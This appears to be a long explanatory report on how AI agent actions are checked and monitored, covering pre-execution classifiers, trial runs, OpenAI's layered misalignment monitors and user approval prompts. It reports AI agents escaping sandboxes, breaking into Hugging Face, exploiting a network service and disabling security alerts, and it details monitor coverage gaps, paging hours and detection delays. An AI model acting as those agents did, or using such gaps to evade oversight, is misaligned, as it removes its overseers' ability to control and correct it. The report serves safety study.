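In another of Wu and Gong's cases, a user asks an agent to read an overview written for a partner company, read a confidential financial report, and email the partner a summary of both. Checking each step alone would reveal almost no expected harm, because reading either document harms nobody and emailing a partner is routine. But together, the steps leak confidential financial information to the partner.

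A check on a single step can detect such sequences if it takes earlier steps into account, although *SafetyDrift* (2026) presents them as undetectable by single-step checks. Suppose a leak would do 500 units of harm and one in 1,000 emails to partners contains confidential figures. The expected harm of an average email is then 0.5 units. If the check has a record that the agent has just read the financial report, it might put the probability that this email contains confidential figures at 90%, which raises the expected harm to 450 units.

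Even with a complete record, the relevant steps can be hard to find. *TRACE* (2026) describes long runs in which only a few steps show any sign of risk, or in which an early step causes harm much later. A check on the email can catch the leak only at the last possible moment, whereas a check on the whole request could have flagged it before the agent opened the report.

### Fixed rules and risk ratings

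The simplest check is a list of permitted and forbidden actions. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) describes one that by default refuses commands such as `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders, and `sudo`, which grants administrator rights, runs commands that only read files without approval, and sends everything else for approval. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) instead sorts actions into five classes by how reversible they are, and by default asks for approval in the three riskiest. It does not substitute reversibility for severity or authorisation, because an action can hurt people before anyone undoes it.

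Rules like these are fast and predictable, but a list of commands would miss the harm in both examples, because `make clean` does not look dangerous and such a list allows actions like reading the financial report.

A classifier can take more of the context into account. In *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators rated 4,939 actions on 193 websites. They rated an action safe if it had no lasting effect, low-risk if it had minor effects that the user could reverse, and high-risk if its effects were serious or irreversible, or could reach other people. For example, they rated adding an item to a shopping cart as low-risk and posting a public review as high-risk.

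The researchers then asked AI models to rate the same actions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 caught between 24% and 59% of the high-risk actions, depending on the websites and whether the models saw a screenshot or text. GPT-4o-mini caught 64% to 80% in one of these formats, but it rated at most 22% of the low-risk actions correctly, so it seems to have a lower threshold for calling an action risky rather than better judgment.

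Training on the labelled actions helped much more. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, went from catching 14% to 22% of high-risk actions to catching 67% to 90%. It did worst on social and entertainment sites, which were left out of the training. Zheng and colleagues consider even a 95% detection rate too low, since one risky action in 20 would get through.

These models are now old, but some of their errors show why the task is hard. They often rated a "Checkout" button as high-risk, although clicking it may only open another page. They also tended to rate every step of a passport application as high-risk, when only the final "Submit" has serious consequences.

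Newer classifiers can also misjudge what the user has authorised. *StepGuard* (2026) analyses 307 false alarms from a classifier that checks each action before it runs. In 44% of them, the agent was using a sensitive tool for a harmless purpose. *OSGuard* (2026) addresses this by comparing each action with the user's original instruction, so its check can block an action as "unrelated" to the task as well as "unsafe". But if the instruction is vague, as "clear old files" was, the comparison may not show whether the user authorised the action.

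### Predicting the next state

Some checks use a "world model", an AI model that predicts how an action will change the agent's surroundings. *SeerGuard* (2026) uses one to check agents that operate phones. It screens the user's instruction, then predicts the consequences of each action the agent proposes and assesses their risk before the agent acts.

*SafePred* (2026) reports that a similar system raised compliance with safety policies from 55% to 98% on WASP, a test of web agents. The evidence is less clear for long-term risks, which prediction should help with most. In tasks testing these risks, agents complied 93% of the time without any check and 100% with SafePred, but a generic defence also reached 100%. Agents using SafePred completed 35% of the tasks, compared with 2% under the generic defence.

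In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined whether the predictions themselves caused such gains. They ran four current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on office-style computer tasks and simulated household chores. The agents worked without predictions, with predictions on request, or with a check that blocked any action it predicted would be unsafe.

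Optional predictions helped some models and hurt others. On the computer tasks, the blocking check raised all four models' safety scores by 3 to 10 points out of 100. With the check, GPT-5.6 Terra's score for completing tasks fell by about 5 points, while Gemini's barely changed. In the household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini but fell for the other three, by amounts ranging from slight to substantial.

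Blocking also required about six times as much text processing on the computer tasks and three times as much on the chores. *DreamGuard* (2026) likewise warns that having a language model look ahead before every action can take a lot of computation.

Zhao and colleagues had models forecast the risk of later steps in recorded runs, and the predictions got worse further ahead. Several models missed many more of the risky steps after the first step. Their overall accuracy often stayed high anyway, because most steps were harmless.

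One test replaced the explanation for each block with irrelevant text. With Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the safety score by 3 points and lowered the completion score by 10. Another test reversed the predictions, so that dangerous actions looked safe and safe ones dangerous. The safety score reached 90, but the completion score fell to 14. An agent that does very little has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score does not prove that a check can predict harm.

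A forecast of no risk could also make agents less careful. In one recorded run, an agent took such a forecast as confirmation and published its work without checking further.

### Where is the run heading?

Another approach is to estimate the chance that a run will eventually go wrong, whatever the next action is. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system first called Pro2Guard, gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The method reduces each moment of a recorded run to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one combination of facts leads to another, and turns the counts into a table of probabilities called a Markov chain.

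Suppose the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on. In four out of five recorded cases it next turned the stove off, and in the fifth it left the room. Once outside, it was equally likely to come back in time or stay away too long. Let *x* be the chance of an eventual violation from inside the kitchen and *y* the chance from outside. Then

*x* = 0.2*y* and *y* = 0.5 + 0.5*x*

so *x* is about 11% and *y* about 56%. If the monitor requires at least a 90% chance of staying safe, it will step in while the robot is still beside the stove.

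Wang and colleagues tested the method in seven simulated driving scenarios that ended in a collision or a broken traffic law. The driving software was not a language model, but the method needs only a record of what the system does. The monitor gave a warning before every violation. The required chance of staying safe determined how early the warnings came and how many were false:

| Required chance of staying safe | Lead time in the seven scenarios | Safe runs with a false alarm |
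|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
| 70% | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |

The longest lead time, nearly 39 seconds, came at a setting that also raised an alarm on every safe run. At the setting with no false alarms, three of the seven warnings counted as hits arrived less than a second before the violation, too late for any driver to use.

In simulated household tasks, an agent using GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely in 41% of runs and completed 59% of its tasks. When the strictest monitor stopped the agent at any predicted danger, unsafe runs fell to 3% and completed tasks to 10%. When the monitor instead told the agent about the risk and let it reconsider, 14% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 48% of its tasks.

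The method requires someone to define in advance what counts as unsafe, and it assumes that the chosen facts include everything relevant from the past. If "has read the financial report" is not among them, the monitor will miss the leak. Wang and colleagues used only 30 recorded runs per scenario, fewer than the number they calculate is needed for a formal guarantee.

### A trial run in a copy

If a command can be run somewhere harmless, the check can observe its effects instead of predicting them. Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that does this for agents that write software. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, cuts off the network and runs the command there. It then gives a separate AI model, the approver, a short report of what changed, which files the command read and what it tried to send. If the approver finds that the effects fit the user's request, the system keeps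 the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason.

To test it, they wrote 102 tasks in which a tool that the user wants to run secretly deletes or overwrites an important file. Each task had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The approver with observed effects stopped the harmful command in 84% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1% of the safe twins. Some of the other checks they tried on the same tasks did far worse:

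| Check | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | – |
| Fixed rules, with an AI model for unclear cases | 70% | 2% |
| A general safety classifier | 63% | 16% |
| Approver that reads the whole conversation | 18% | 62% |
| The same approver with predicted effects | 4% | 62% |
| The same approver with observed effects | 8% | 1% |

Showing the approver predicted effects prevented slightly more harm than showing it observed ones, but with predictions it still blocked most of the safe twins. A prediction often didn't settle whether the tool was dangerous, and the approver blocked the command when it was unsure. The trial run supplied the missing fact, such as the folder's name in the deletion example. A typical decision took about three seconds, and the trial run added half a second if the approver allowed the command.

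These tasks are a weaker test of authorisation, because no user would want a tool to secretly destroy an important file. In a broader set of 682 tasks, Caper cut harmful outcomes from 20% to 7%, compared with 15% for the best existing system tested. The share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57% to 49%, because agents more often declined or stopped to ask.

A trial run cannot contain effects that reach outside the copy. *Speculative Actions* (2025), which proposes running an agent's likely next actions early to save time, similarly excludes irreversible orders and deletions. Wu and colleagues point out that a tool may behave differently the second time it runs, and that a malicious one could detect the trial and wait for the real run to do harm. A safe result for one step also does not make later steps safe. When Zhao and colleagues gave an agent feedback from real trials of its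 proposed actions, it still broke rules later in the run.

A company can also test an action on a copy of its records. Wu and Gong's Sentinel keeps a map of people, documents and permissions. Before an agent sends an email, Sentinel adds the proposed flow of information to a copy of the map and checks the result against seven rules. In the example of the leaked finances, it finds that an internal report would reach an outsider and blocks the email. If the map lacks a fact needed to apply a rule, Sentinel asks the user.

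Across all five models' runs, Sentinel blocked 88% of policy violations and about 2% of harmless runs. A simple filter that looked for words such as "salary" also blocked about 2% of harmless runs, but only 40% of violations. Using more information about the company therefore more than doubled the share of violations caught, without adding false alarms. The test favoured Sentinel, though, because Wu and Gong designed both the cases and the rules, and their map was complete, whereas few companies have an up-to-date record of who may see every file.

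### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some researchers argue, on mathematical grounds, that no check could be perfect. Suppose a checker could always determine correctly, for any program, whether it would ever delete the customer records. For any program X, someone could write a second program that runs X in a sealed simulation and deletes the records if and only if X finishes. Checking the second program would then reveal whether X ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

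In 1953, Henry Rice proved that no general procedure can decide whether what a program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies the theorem to AI and concludes that no general procedure can decide whether a sufficiently general system will behave safely on all possible inputs.

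The theorem is compatible with verifying particular programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proves a similar result but emphasises that it concerns an arbitrary AI system, and that developers could still build systems with guarantees from the start. A check can also still run one command in a copy for ten seconds and look at the result. The theorem does not determine how often a practical check will be wrong. In the tests above, missing facts and poor predictions were enough to explain many of the errors.

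A cautious check can also avoid the problem by refusing any action it cannot verify is harmless. If its facts and its definition of harm are correct, it will never approve a harmful action. The theorem then implies that a check covering all programs must refuse some harmless ones, but does not determine how many.

In the earlier example, a company's agents take a million actions a year, of which 100 are harmful. A cautious check that could verify 95% of the harmless actions would refuse all 100 harmful ones and about 50,000 harmless ones. Reviewing those refusals at two and a half minutes each would take more than 2,000 hours a year. The monitor with the looser threshold caught 99 of the 100 harmful actions with about 10,000 false alarms, so the cautious check would refuse about 40,000 more harmless actions to stop one more harmful one. That would be worthwhile only if the harm from that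 one action were worse than 40,000 interruptions.

A company could give its agents actions that are easier to verify. For example, it could replace open-ended deletion commands with one that accepts only a list of files and keeps them for thirty days before deleting them. A program can check whether a command has this form by reading its text, so Rice's theorem does not apply to that check.

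## How quickly do automated monitors catch AI agents misbehaving?

Checks like Caper and Sentinel hold an action until they have evaluated it. OpenAI's monitors for its own agents mostly review what an agent has already done, so that someone can stop what it does next. Whether this warns people in time depends on *T*, the time from the start of a harmful action to the point of no return.

If an agent emails a confidential report to an outsider, *T* is close to zero. Finding the email in a log, alerting someone and waiting for a decision all take longer, so even a very fast monitor can't prevent the leak. It can only help someone stop the next email. Other harms build up over hours. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that in March an AI agent inside Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught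 it. Stopping it after 20 minutes would have cut the exposure time by five-sixths, although anyone who had already copied the data would still have it.

A pre-execution check avoids this race, but the agent has to wait for it. Caper took about three seconds for a typical decision. At that speed, checking a million actions a year would add about 830 hours of waiting across all of a company's agents. After-the-fact monitoring can run alongside the work. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's training runs don't have to wait for its monitors to finish every investigation.

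After-the-fact monitoring can sometimes warn of an irreversible act if the agent writes down its plan first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plans for days, so their messages would have given a monitor cues long before they took any data. But a model's written reasoning does not always describe its goals accurately, according to research by Anthropic and others cited in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

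### OpenAI's four layers

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that read its internal coding agents' sessions after they had ended and sent the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes. If an agent did something harmful ten minutes into a three-hour session, nobody would hear of it for almost three hours. OpenAI said the monitor covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but that figure did not include the hacking tests that led to the July attack.

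OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on October 29, 2026, describes a larger system with four layers. The first layer uses little enough computing power to run on a great deal of activity, and each later layer uses more on fewer cases.

| Layer | What it does | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0: activation probes | Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity | On most monitored activity, but not on frontier training or internal use of Codex |
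| 1: reviewer | An AI model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use | On whatever the probes flag and a random 5% of the rest; in frontier training and internal Codex use, at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work |
| 2: investigator | An AI agent reads the full history and can run code in isolation to examine the evidence | When the reviewer flags something |
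| 3: automated investigation | Compares the agent's transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents | On flagged cases from sensitive work, such as training, evaluations and internal Codex use |

According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI is moving towards checking Codex, its coding agent, and frontier training at least every 30 minutes. Frontier training here is reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI's most advanced models learn from rewards. A turn is everything the agent does before it hands control back, and it can take a long time.

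OpenAI tuned the probes to catch as many cases as possible, accepting false alarms as a result. The later layers then check the alarms, as the students in Manzey's second experiment could do before acting. In OpenAI's system, AI models do most of the checking, so a false alarm uses computing power before it takes up anyone's attention.

Layer 3 also combines the alerts from OpenAI's network tools with the reasons in the agents' transcripts. OpenAI had kept the two separate before the July attack.

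Screening in stages can miss harmful cases because every stage has to pass a case on before it reaches a person. If each of the four layers passed on 95% of the harmful cases it received, and their errors were unrelated, only about 81% would reach a person.

OpenAI includes the random 5% because it is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Random sampling is a sensible way to find what the probes miss, but it works slowly when harm is rare. If the probes missed ten harmful actions in a year, a 5% sample would contain 0.5 of them on average, and there is about a 60% chance that it would contain none. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

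### From alert to pause

When paging is on, OpenAI's most urgent alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes of the first alert. But OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from paging people around the clock for everything. Only alerts about frontier training can page someone at any hour. Alerts about other activity page people during working hours, except for internal Codex use, where paging is off.

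When alerts about some work page people only during working hours, the day of the week can matter more than the monitor's speed. The July attack began in an evaluation, and if working hours run from nine to six on weekdays, an alert about an evaluation at 6:05 p.m. on a Friday could wait almost 63 hours for a person to see it.

Forlini reports that under a rule OpenAI introduced in August, monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation. The agent could therefore continue for up to an hour after detection, in addition to any time that passed before detection.

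An hour is too long for the deletion example, where the storage system erases the files after ten minutes. But the rule addresses the step at which the slow engineer failed. A short enough limit would have required her to pause the run while she was still trying to reach her colleague. The rule also covers decisions to let a run continue, like the one on June 27.

CyberScoop reported that unresolved problems would pause the work automatically, and some critical alerts can already do that. But on October 29, OpenAI was still building the safeguard that would pause an activity whenever nobody had dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Until that safeguard is finished, the time limit does little unless a person is available to see the alert.

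### A replay and a live escape

To test the new system, OpenAI fed it the recorded behaviour of the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped from their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the breach. Even if paging staff took 15 minutes and deciding what to do took another 30, they would have had more than 29 hours left.

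Thirty hours would probably have been enough warning even if staff were paged only during working hours. The breach came on a Friday evening in California, so the alert would have arrived by Thursday afternoon. Someone who first read it at nine on Friday morning would still have had 12 hours to stop the tests. But if the agents had escaped on a Friday evening, the 30 hours would have passed before staff could be paged on Monday.

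The half-hour figure depends on what counts as the first escape. Agents reached an outside website through OpenAI's software server on July 8, three days before the breach. An alert a little over 30 hours before the breach would have come on July 9, the day two agents separately took control of the machines hosting their sandboxes. According to OpenAI, one agent gained a route to the internet later that night. The company therefore seems to have counted the half hour from an escape on July 9. The alert would have come more than a day after the first outside connection, but still in time.

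A replay is also an easier test than a new incident. OpenAI expanded its monitors after this attack, and the people who improved them knew what it looked like. They could hardly avoid building a system that recognises it, much as Fischhoff's readers could not ignore the result of the war. OpenAI ran the replay itself and has published no independent validation. Replaying one attack also doesn't measure how often the same settings would raise false alarms on ordinary work, and OpenAI limits its paging because of false alarms.

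The replay also leaves out the staff's decision, which was wrong after both of the alerts before the breach. With a simulation, the company can show that a page would have gone out, but not that the person reading it would have understood what it meant without knowing that Hugging Face came next.

Better evidence comes from a live case on September 20, when a model exploited a misconfigured network service during a training run and got onto the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the team could investigate while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused frontier training while it strengthened its containment.

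Nobody had given the monitors or the staff any information about what to expect that day, which was a Sunday. The response was still far faster than on July 19, when five and a half hours passed between the first alert and the first attempt to stop the tests. But this was a training run, and OpenAI now pages people at any hour only for training runs. An alert about an evaluation might have waited until Monday.

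Eighteen minutes was quick enough to interrupt an agent that had just escaped, but it would have been too slow to save the files in the deletion example, which were gone after ten minutes. One success also doesn't show how often the monitors catch escapes, because nobody may know about the ones they missed. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the July version of the system, before the expansion, and found a number of vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

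### How much do the monitors miss?

OpenAI has not published detection rates for the October system, so outsiders can't tell what share of cases even its best monitor misses. The company tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. It says that monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those using GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. Part of that lead arose because OpenAI had tuned the monitor's instructions for Sol.

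A monitor's miss rate is hard to measure, even for the company that runs it. When OpenAI described its earlier monitor in March, it said it could not yet confidently measure how much the monitor missed in open-ended real traffic, IT Brief UK reported. Testers know where the harm is in a simulated attack, but in ordinary work someone would have to find the missed cases another way to count them.

An agent can also disable alerts by accident. OpenAI describes a user who told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts. Anyone waiting for those alerts would have been in the same position as the controller in Zurich, whose screen didn't show that its conflict alert was off. Regular test messages would let an overseer tell whether a monitor had nothing to report or had been disconnected.

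A model that loses reward during training whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a run.

### Stopping the action instead

Codex has a feature called auto-review that checks actions before they run, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a similar one called auto mode. OpenAI had removed such safeguards from the tests that led to the July attack. Afterwards, according to CyberScoop, it ran auto-review on a set of the agents' runs to see what the check would have flagged. OpenAI concludes that the guardrails on its products would have identified the behaviour as unsafe.

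This is also a replay, with the same weaknesses, but it addresses a different question. A pre-execution check only has to stop the next action, rather than reach a person before the breach. It gets another chance at each later step, so an agent would have to get past it many times in a long attack.

The check is useful only if it rarely blocks ordinary work. Caper stopped the harmful command in 84% of its dangerous tasks and blocked 1% of the harmless ones. At those rates, a check on the million actions in the earlier example, 100 of them harmful, would miss 16 harmful actions and block about 10,000 harmless ones. Those false alarms would be as numerous as the ones from the monitor with the looser threshold, but they need not take 420 hours of the engineer's time, because a blocked agent can often try something else without involving her.

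After-the-fact monitoring could then prevent some of the 16. If half of them did their harm at once and half over several hours, and the monitor caught 90% of the slow ones in time, it would prevent about seven, leaving nine, including all eight immediate ones. More might remain, because both systems can lack the same fact. If no record shows that a customer still needs a file, the pre-execution check may approve its deletion and the later monitor may fail to flag it.

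OpenAI notes that safeguards that block actions also limit what it can learn about how its models would behave without them. To find out whether a new model is safer than the last, a company may need to watch both in a setting where they could misbehave.

Some of the protection comes from the software and instructions a model runs with, rather than from monitoring. The technical report on the attack, as quoted by CyberScoop, found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and instructions. If harmful attempts become that much rarer, monitors will miss fewer of them, but a larger share of their alarms will be false.

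### What monitoring costs

Forlini reports that OpenAI expects its new security controls, which include the monitors, to increase the computing needed for some parts of training by about 20% on average. In June, Google DeepMind published a roadmap for monitoring the agents that write code and act on its internal systems. Srikumar and Nguyen quote its warning that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them".

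Better design can make monitoring cheaper. Anthropic uses classifiers to detect policy violations in what its models write, and these once added 23% to its computing costs. It cut that to about 1% by running a light check on everything and the expensive analysis only on the small share that looked risky. OpenAI's layers work the same way. This approach depends on the light check, however, because any violation it misses never reaches the expensive analysis.

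Smaller companies have monitoring problems that a bigger computing budget wouldn't solve. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and collect their credit histories. Recording every step would be impractically expensive, and the records are scattered among suppliers that don't share them. When a monitor flags a case, the reviewer has to judge whether the agent's decision was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as practice with alerts. Security analysts already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of analysts experience burnout.

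Coverage is also uneven at OpenAI. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, says it monitors its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including every internal use that involves tools. OpenAI does not routinely send flagged cases from external use to its own staff. The system can pause a conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. It covers only one of the two main interfaces that developers' software uses to access the models, and it may have less context when a customer has an agreement that OpenAI will keep no data. For those customers, a timely warning depends on how quickly their own staff respond.

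### Where to monitor first

A company that can't watch everything closely has to choose what to watch most closely. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, proposes deciding by three properties of an agent: what is at stake, whether its actions can be reversed, and its "affordances", meaning what its design allows it to do. The paper's contributors came from universities, civil society and companies including OpenAI and Microsoft.

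| | Needs closer monitoring | Needs less |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Handles sensitive financial data, affects people's health or can alter critical systems | Schedules meetings or summarises documents |
| Reversibility | Makes payments, deletes data or sends messages | Works in a sandbox or test environment |
| Affordances | Chooses and combines its own tools, and remembers earlier sessions | Uses fixed tools and follows a set procedure |

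The storage agent in the deletion example would need close monitoring on the first two counts, since it can reach customer records and delete them. An agent that summarises meetings would need little monitoring. Srikumar, who also worked on the proposal, and Nguyen argue that companies now tend to decide how much to monitor based on their engineering budget. They compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor based on the price of the sensors.

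Partnership on AI wants checks before actions, during them and across several steps, because no single control catches everything. The time condition suggests when to use each. Reversibility largely determines *T*, so payments, deletions and sent messages need a check before they run. After-the-fact monitoring suits reversible actions and harms that grow slowly. High stakes justify a lower alert threshold, even though it causes more false alarms. Partnership on AI doesn't specify how much monitoring each combination needs, and it reports no test of whether companies that follow its proposal prevent more harm.

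Its table also counts work in a sandbox as reversible, which is true only while the agent stays inside it. OpenAI told reporters in August that it had always watched its "highest risk workloads" closely, yet its misalignment monitors were not running on the July hacking tests. Anyone who assumed that those agents could not get out of the sandbox would have had a reason to put off monitoring them.

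Some people would rather restrict what agents can do than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen reply that restrictions work only against failures someone has predicted, while monitoring is meant to catch the rest. The escapes in July and September support their argument, since both began in environments that engineers had designed to be closed. But monitoring caught the September escape only after the model was out, and OpenAI responded by tightening the restrictions. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. When deciding what to monitor first, it would be safer to rate an agent by what it could reach if it escaped.

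## What can approval prompts and interface design add?

Besides background monitors, many agents rely on the person who gave them the task to check their actions. By default, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code used to show an approval prompt before it ran a command or changed a file, and then waited for the user to click. Such a prompt is a pre-execution check with a person as the judge. The user can take as long as she likes to decide, but the prompt prevents harm only if she refuses the harmful commands.

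Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave 93%. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many users approve by reflex, but grants that most of the commands are probably safe. It published the 97% figure when announcing that auto mode, its automatic check, would replace most prompts by default, so it had a product to promote.

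### What a 97% approval rate can show

Suppose the company's agents take a million actions in a year, 100 of them harmful, and a person sees a prompt before each one. A perfect reviewer would refuse only the 100 harmful actions and approve the other 99.99%. Reviewers who approve 97% refuse 30,000 actions, 300 times the number of harmful ones, and those 30,000 could include all of the harmful actions or none. People also refuse actions for reasons unrelated to harm, such as preferring another method. When harm is rare, careful and careless reviewers can therefore have almost the same approval rate.

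To tell them apart, someone has to plant harmful commands and count how many the reviewers refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew it was an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one of the prompts contained a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

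This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but it doesn't show that the testers ignored what they read. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused ordinary commands. If they refused 3%, as real users did, they were about four and a half times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an ordinary one, which gives a *d′* of about 0.8 in signal detection terms. That would mean they could tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones, but poorly, and had a high threshold for refusing anything.

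Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain the drop, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

Adding their reviews to auto mode would have stopped only six more of the 1,053 commands, raising the total from 937 to 943.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, so the gap doesn't prove that auto mode is safer. But the harm in the manual-approval sessions does show that people sometimes approve seriously harmful actions outside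 an experiment.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Nearly half of its active command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything.

People do object to some kinds of approval request. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. They may reject many plans over taste rather than safety, but they are evidently reading them.

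### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they do so more than 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who have had around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong instead of judging every step.

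The rise in interruptions is evidence that experienced users have not simply stopped paying attention. But they may also interrupt more because they set harder tasks, which need more correction. When Anthropic used its model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing harm was not among the common reasons listed. So neither the interruption rate nor the approval rate measures how much harm people catch.

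Interrupting an agent also puts the user under a time limit, which an approval prompt avoids by waiting for her answer. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and in that time she has to notice a problem, understand it and stop the agent. If the agent is editing a file badly, she can interrupt late and restore the old version, but she can't take back an email it has already sent.

The agent can also stop and ask. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on those complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Users have more time when the agent asks before acting than when they have to interrupt it partway through. But Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

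### What people do with browser warnings

Web browsers have interrupted people with security warnings for much longer than agents have. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data that Firefox and Chrome collected from their users to study more than 25 million warnings. Malware warnings concern sites that may infect a computer, and phishing warnings concern sites that try to trick people, for example into giving up a password. Certificate warnings appear when the browser can't confirm that a site is the one it claims to be. Users could dismiss any of these warnings and continue to the site:

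| Warning | Firefox users who continued | Chrome users who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Nearly all malware and phishing warnings were true, and most people heeded them. Certificate warnings often appeared because the owner had set up the site badly, and people ignored them far more often. Akhawe and Felt note that continuing past such a false warning may be safe and rational. Students in Manzey's experiments similarly ignored alarms when most of them were false.

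Both browsers warned about the same kinds of certificate error, so something else must explain the gap between them. One likely cause is that Firefox could save a user's decision to trust a site, whereas Chrome warned her again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine a user who leaves one suspect site but visits another nine times. She continues past one of two warnings (50%) in Firefox and nine of ten (90%) in Chrome, although her behavior is the same. Claude Code's approval rate similarly depends on how often it repeats a question the user has already answered.

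Extra clicks seem to matter less. Firefox users needed three clicks to get past a certificate warning, but 84% of those who made the first two also made the third.

A person's history with a site also affects whether they heed a warning about it. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, in *Your Reputation Precedes You*, found that Chrome users consistently heeded malware warnings about sites they had not visited before, but were less predictable about familiar ones. People may be similarly unpredictable when warned about an agent that has behaved well for a month.

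The browser research also gives a reason to doubt the 13.6% figure. Earlier laboratory studies had found that most people ignored certificate warnings. Akhawe and Felt report that in one of these studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to continue, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have approved commands they would have refused at work.

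Interface design can change whether people heed a warning. After Google redesigned Chrome's certificate warning to make the safe choice more prominent, the share of people who heeded it rose from 37% to 62%.

### Warnings people stop seeing

People can respond less to a warning as it is repeated, even if it is always true. This is called habituation. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. A review, *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, describes a study in which people spent about 15 seconds on a message at first, but only two seconds once they had seen it three times. Part of that drop is reasonable, since rereading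 the same text takes less time.

Behaviour changes as well. In *Tuning out security warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed people for three weeks as they installed phone apps and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. By the end, people heeded the warnings much less. When the warnings' appearance kept changing, adherence fell more slowly and was still high after three weeks. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from the researchers' university, BYU Marriott School of Business, reports a 20% improvement.

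Changing the appearance of Claude Code's prompts might therefore keep people reading them for longer. But three weeks of installing apps produces far fewer prompts than a day with a coding agent, and an unfamiliar layout may take longer to understand. Reading more carefully also won't help much if the prompt shows a command the user can't understand.

### Asking only about serious steps

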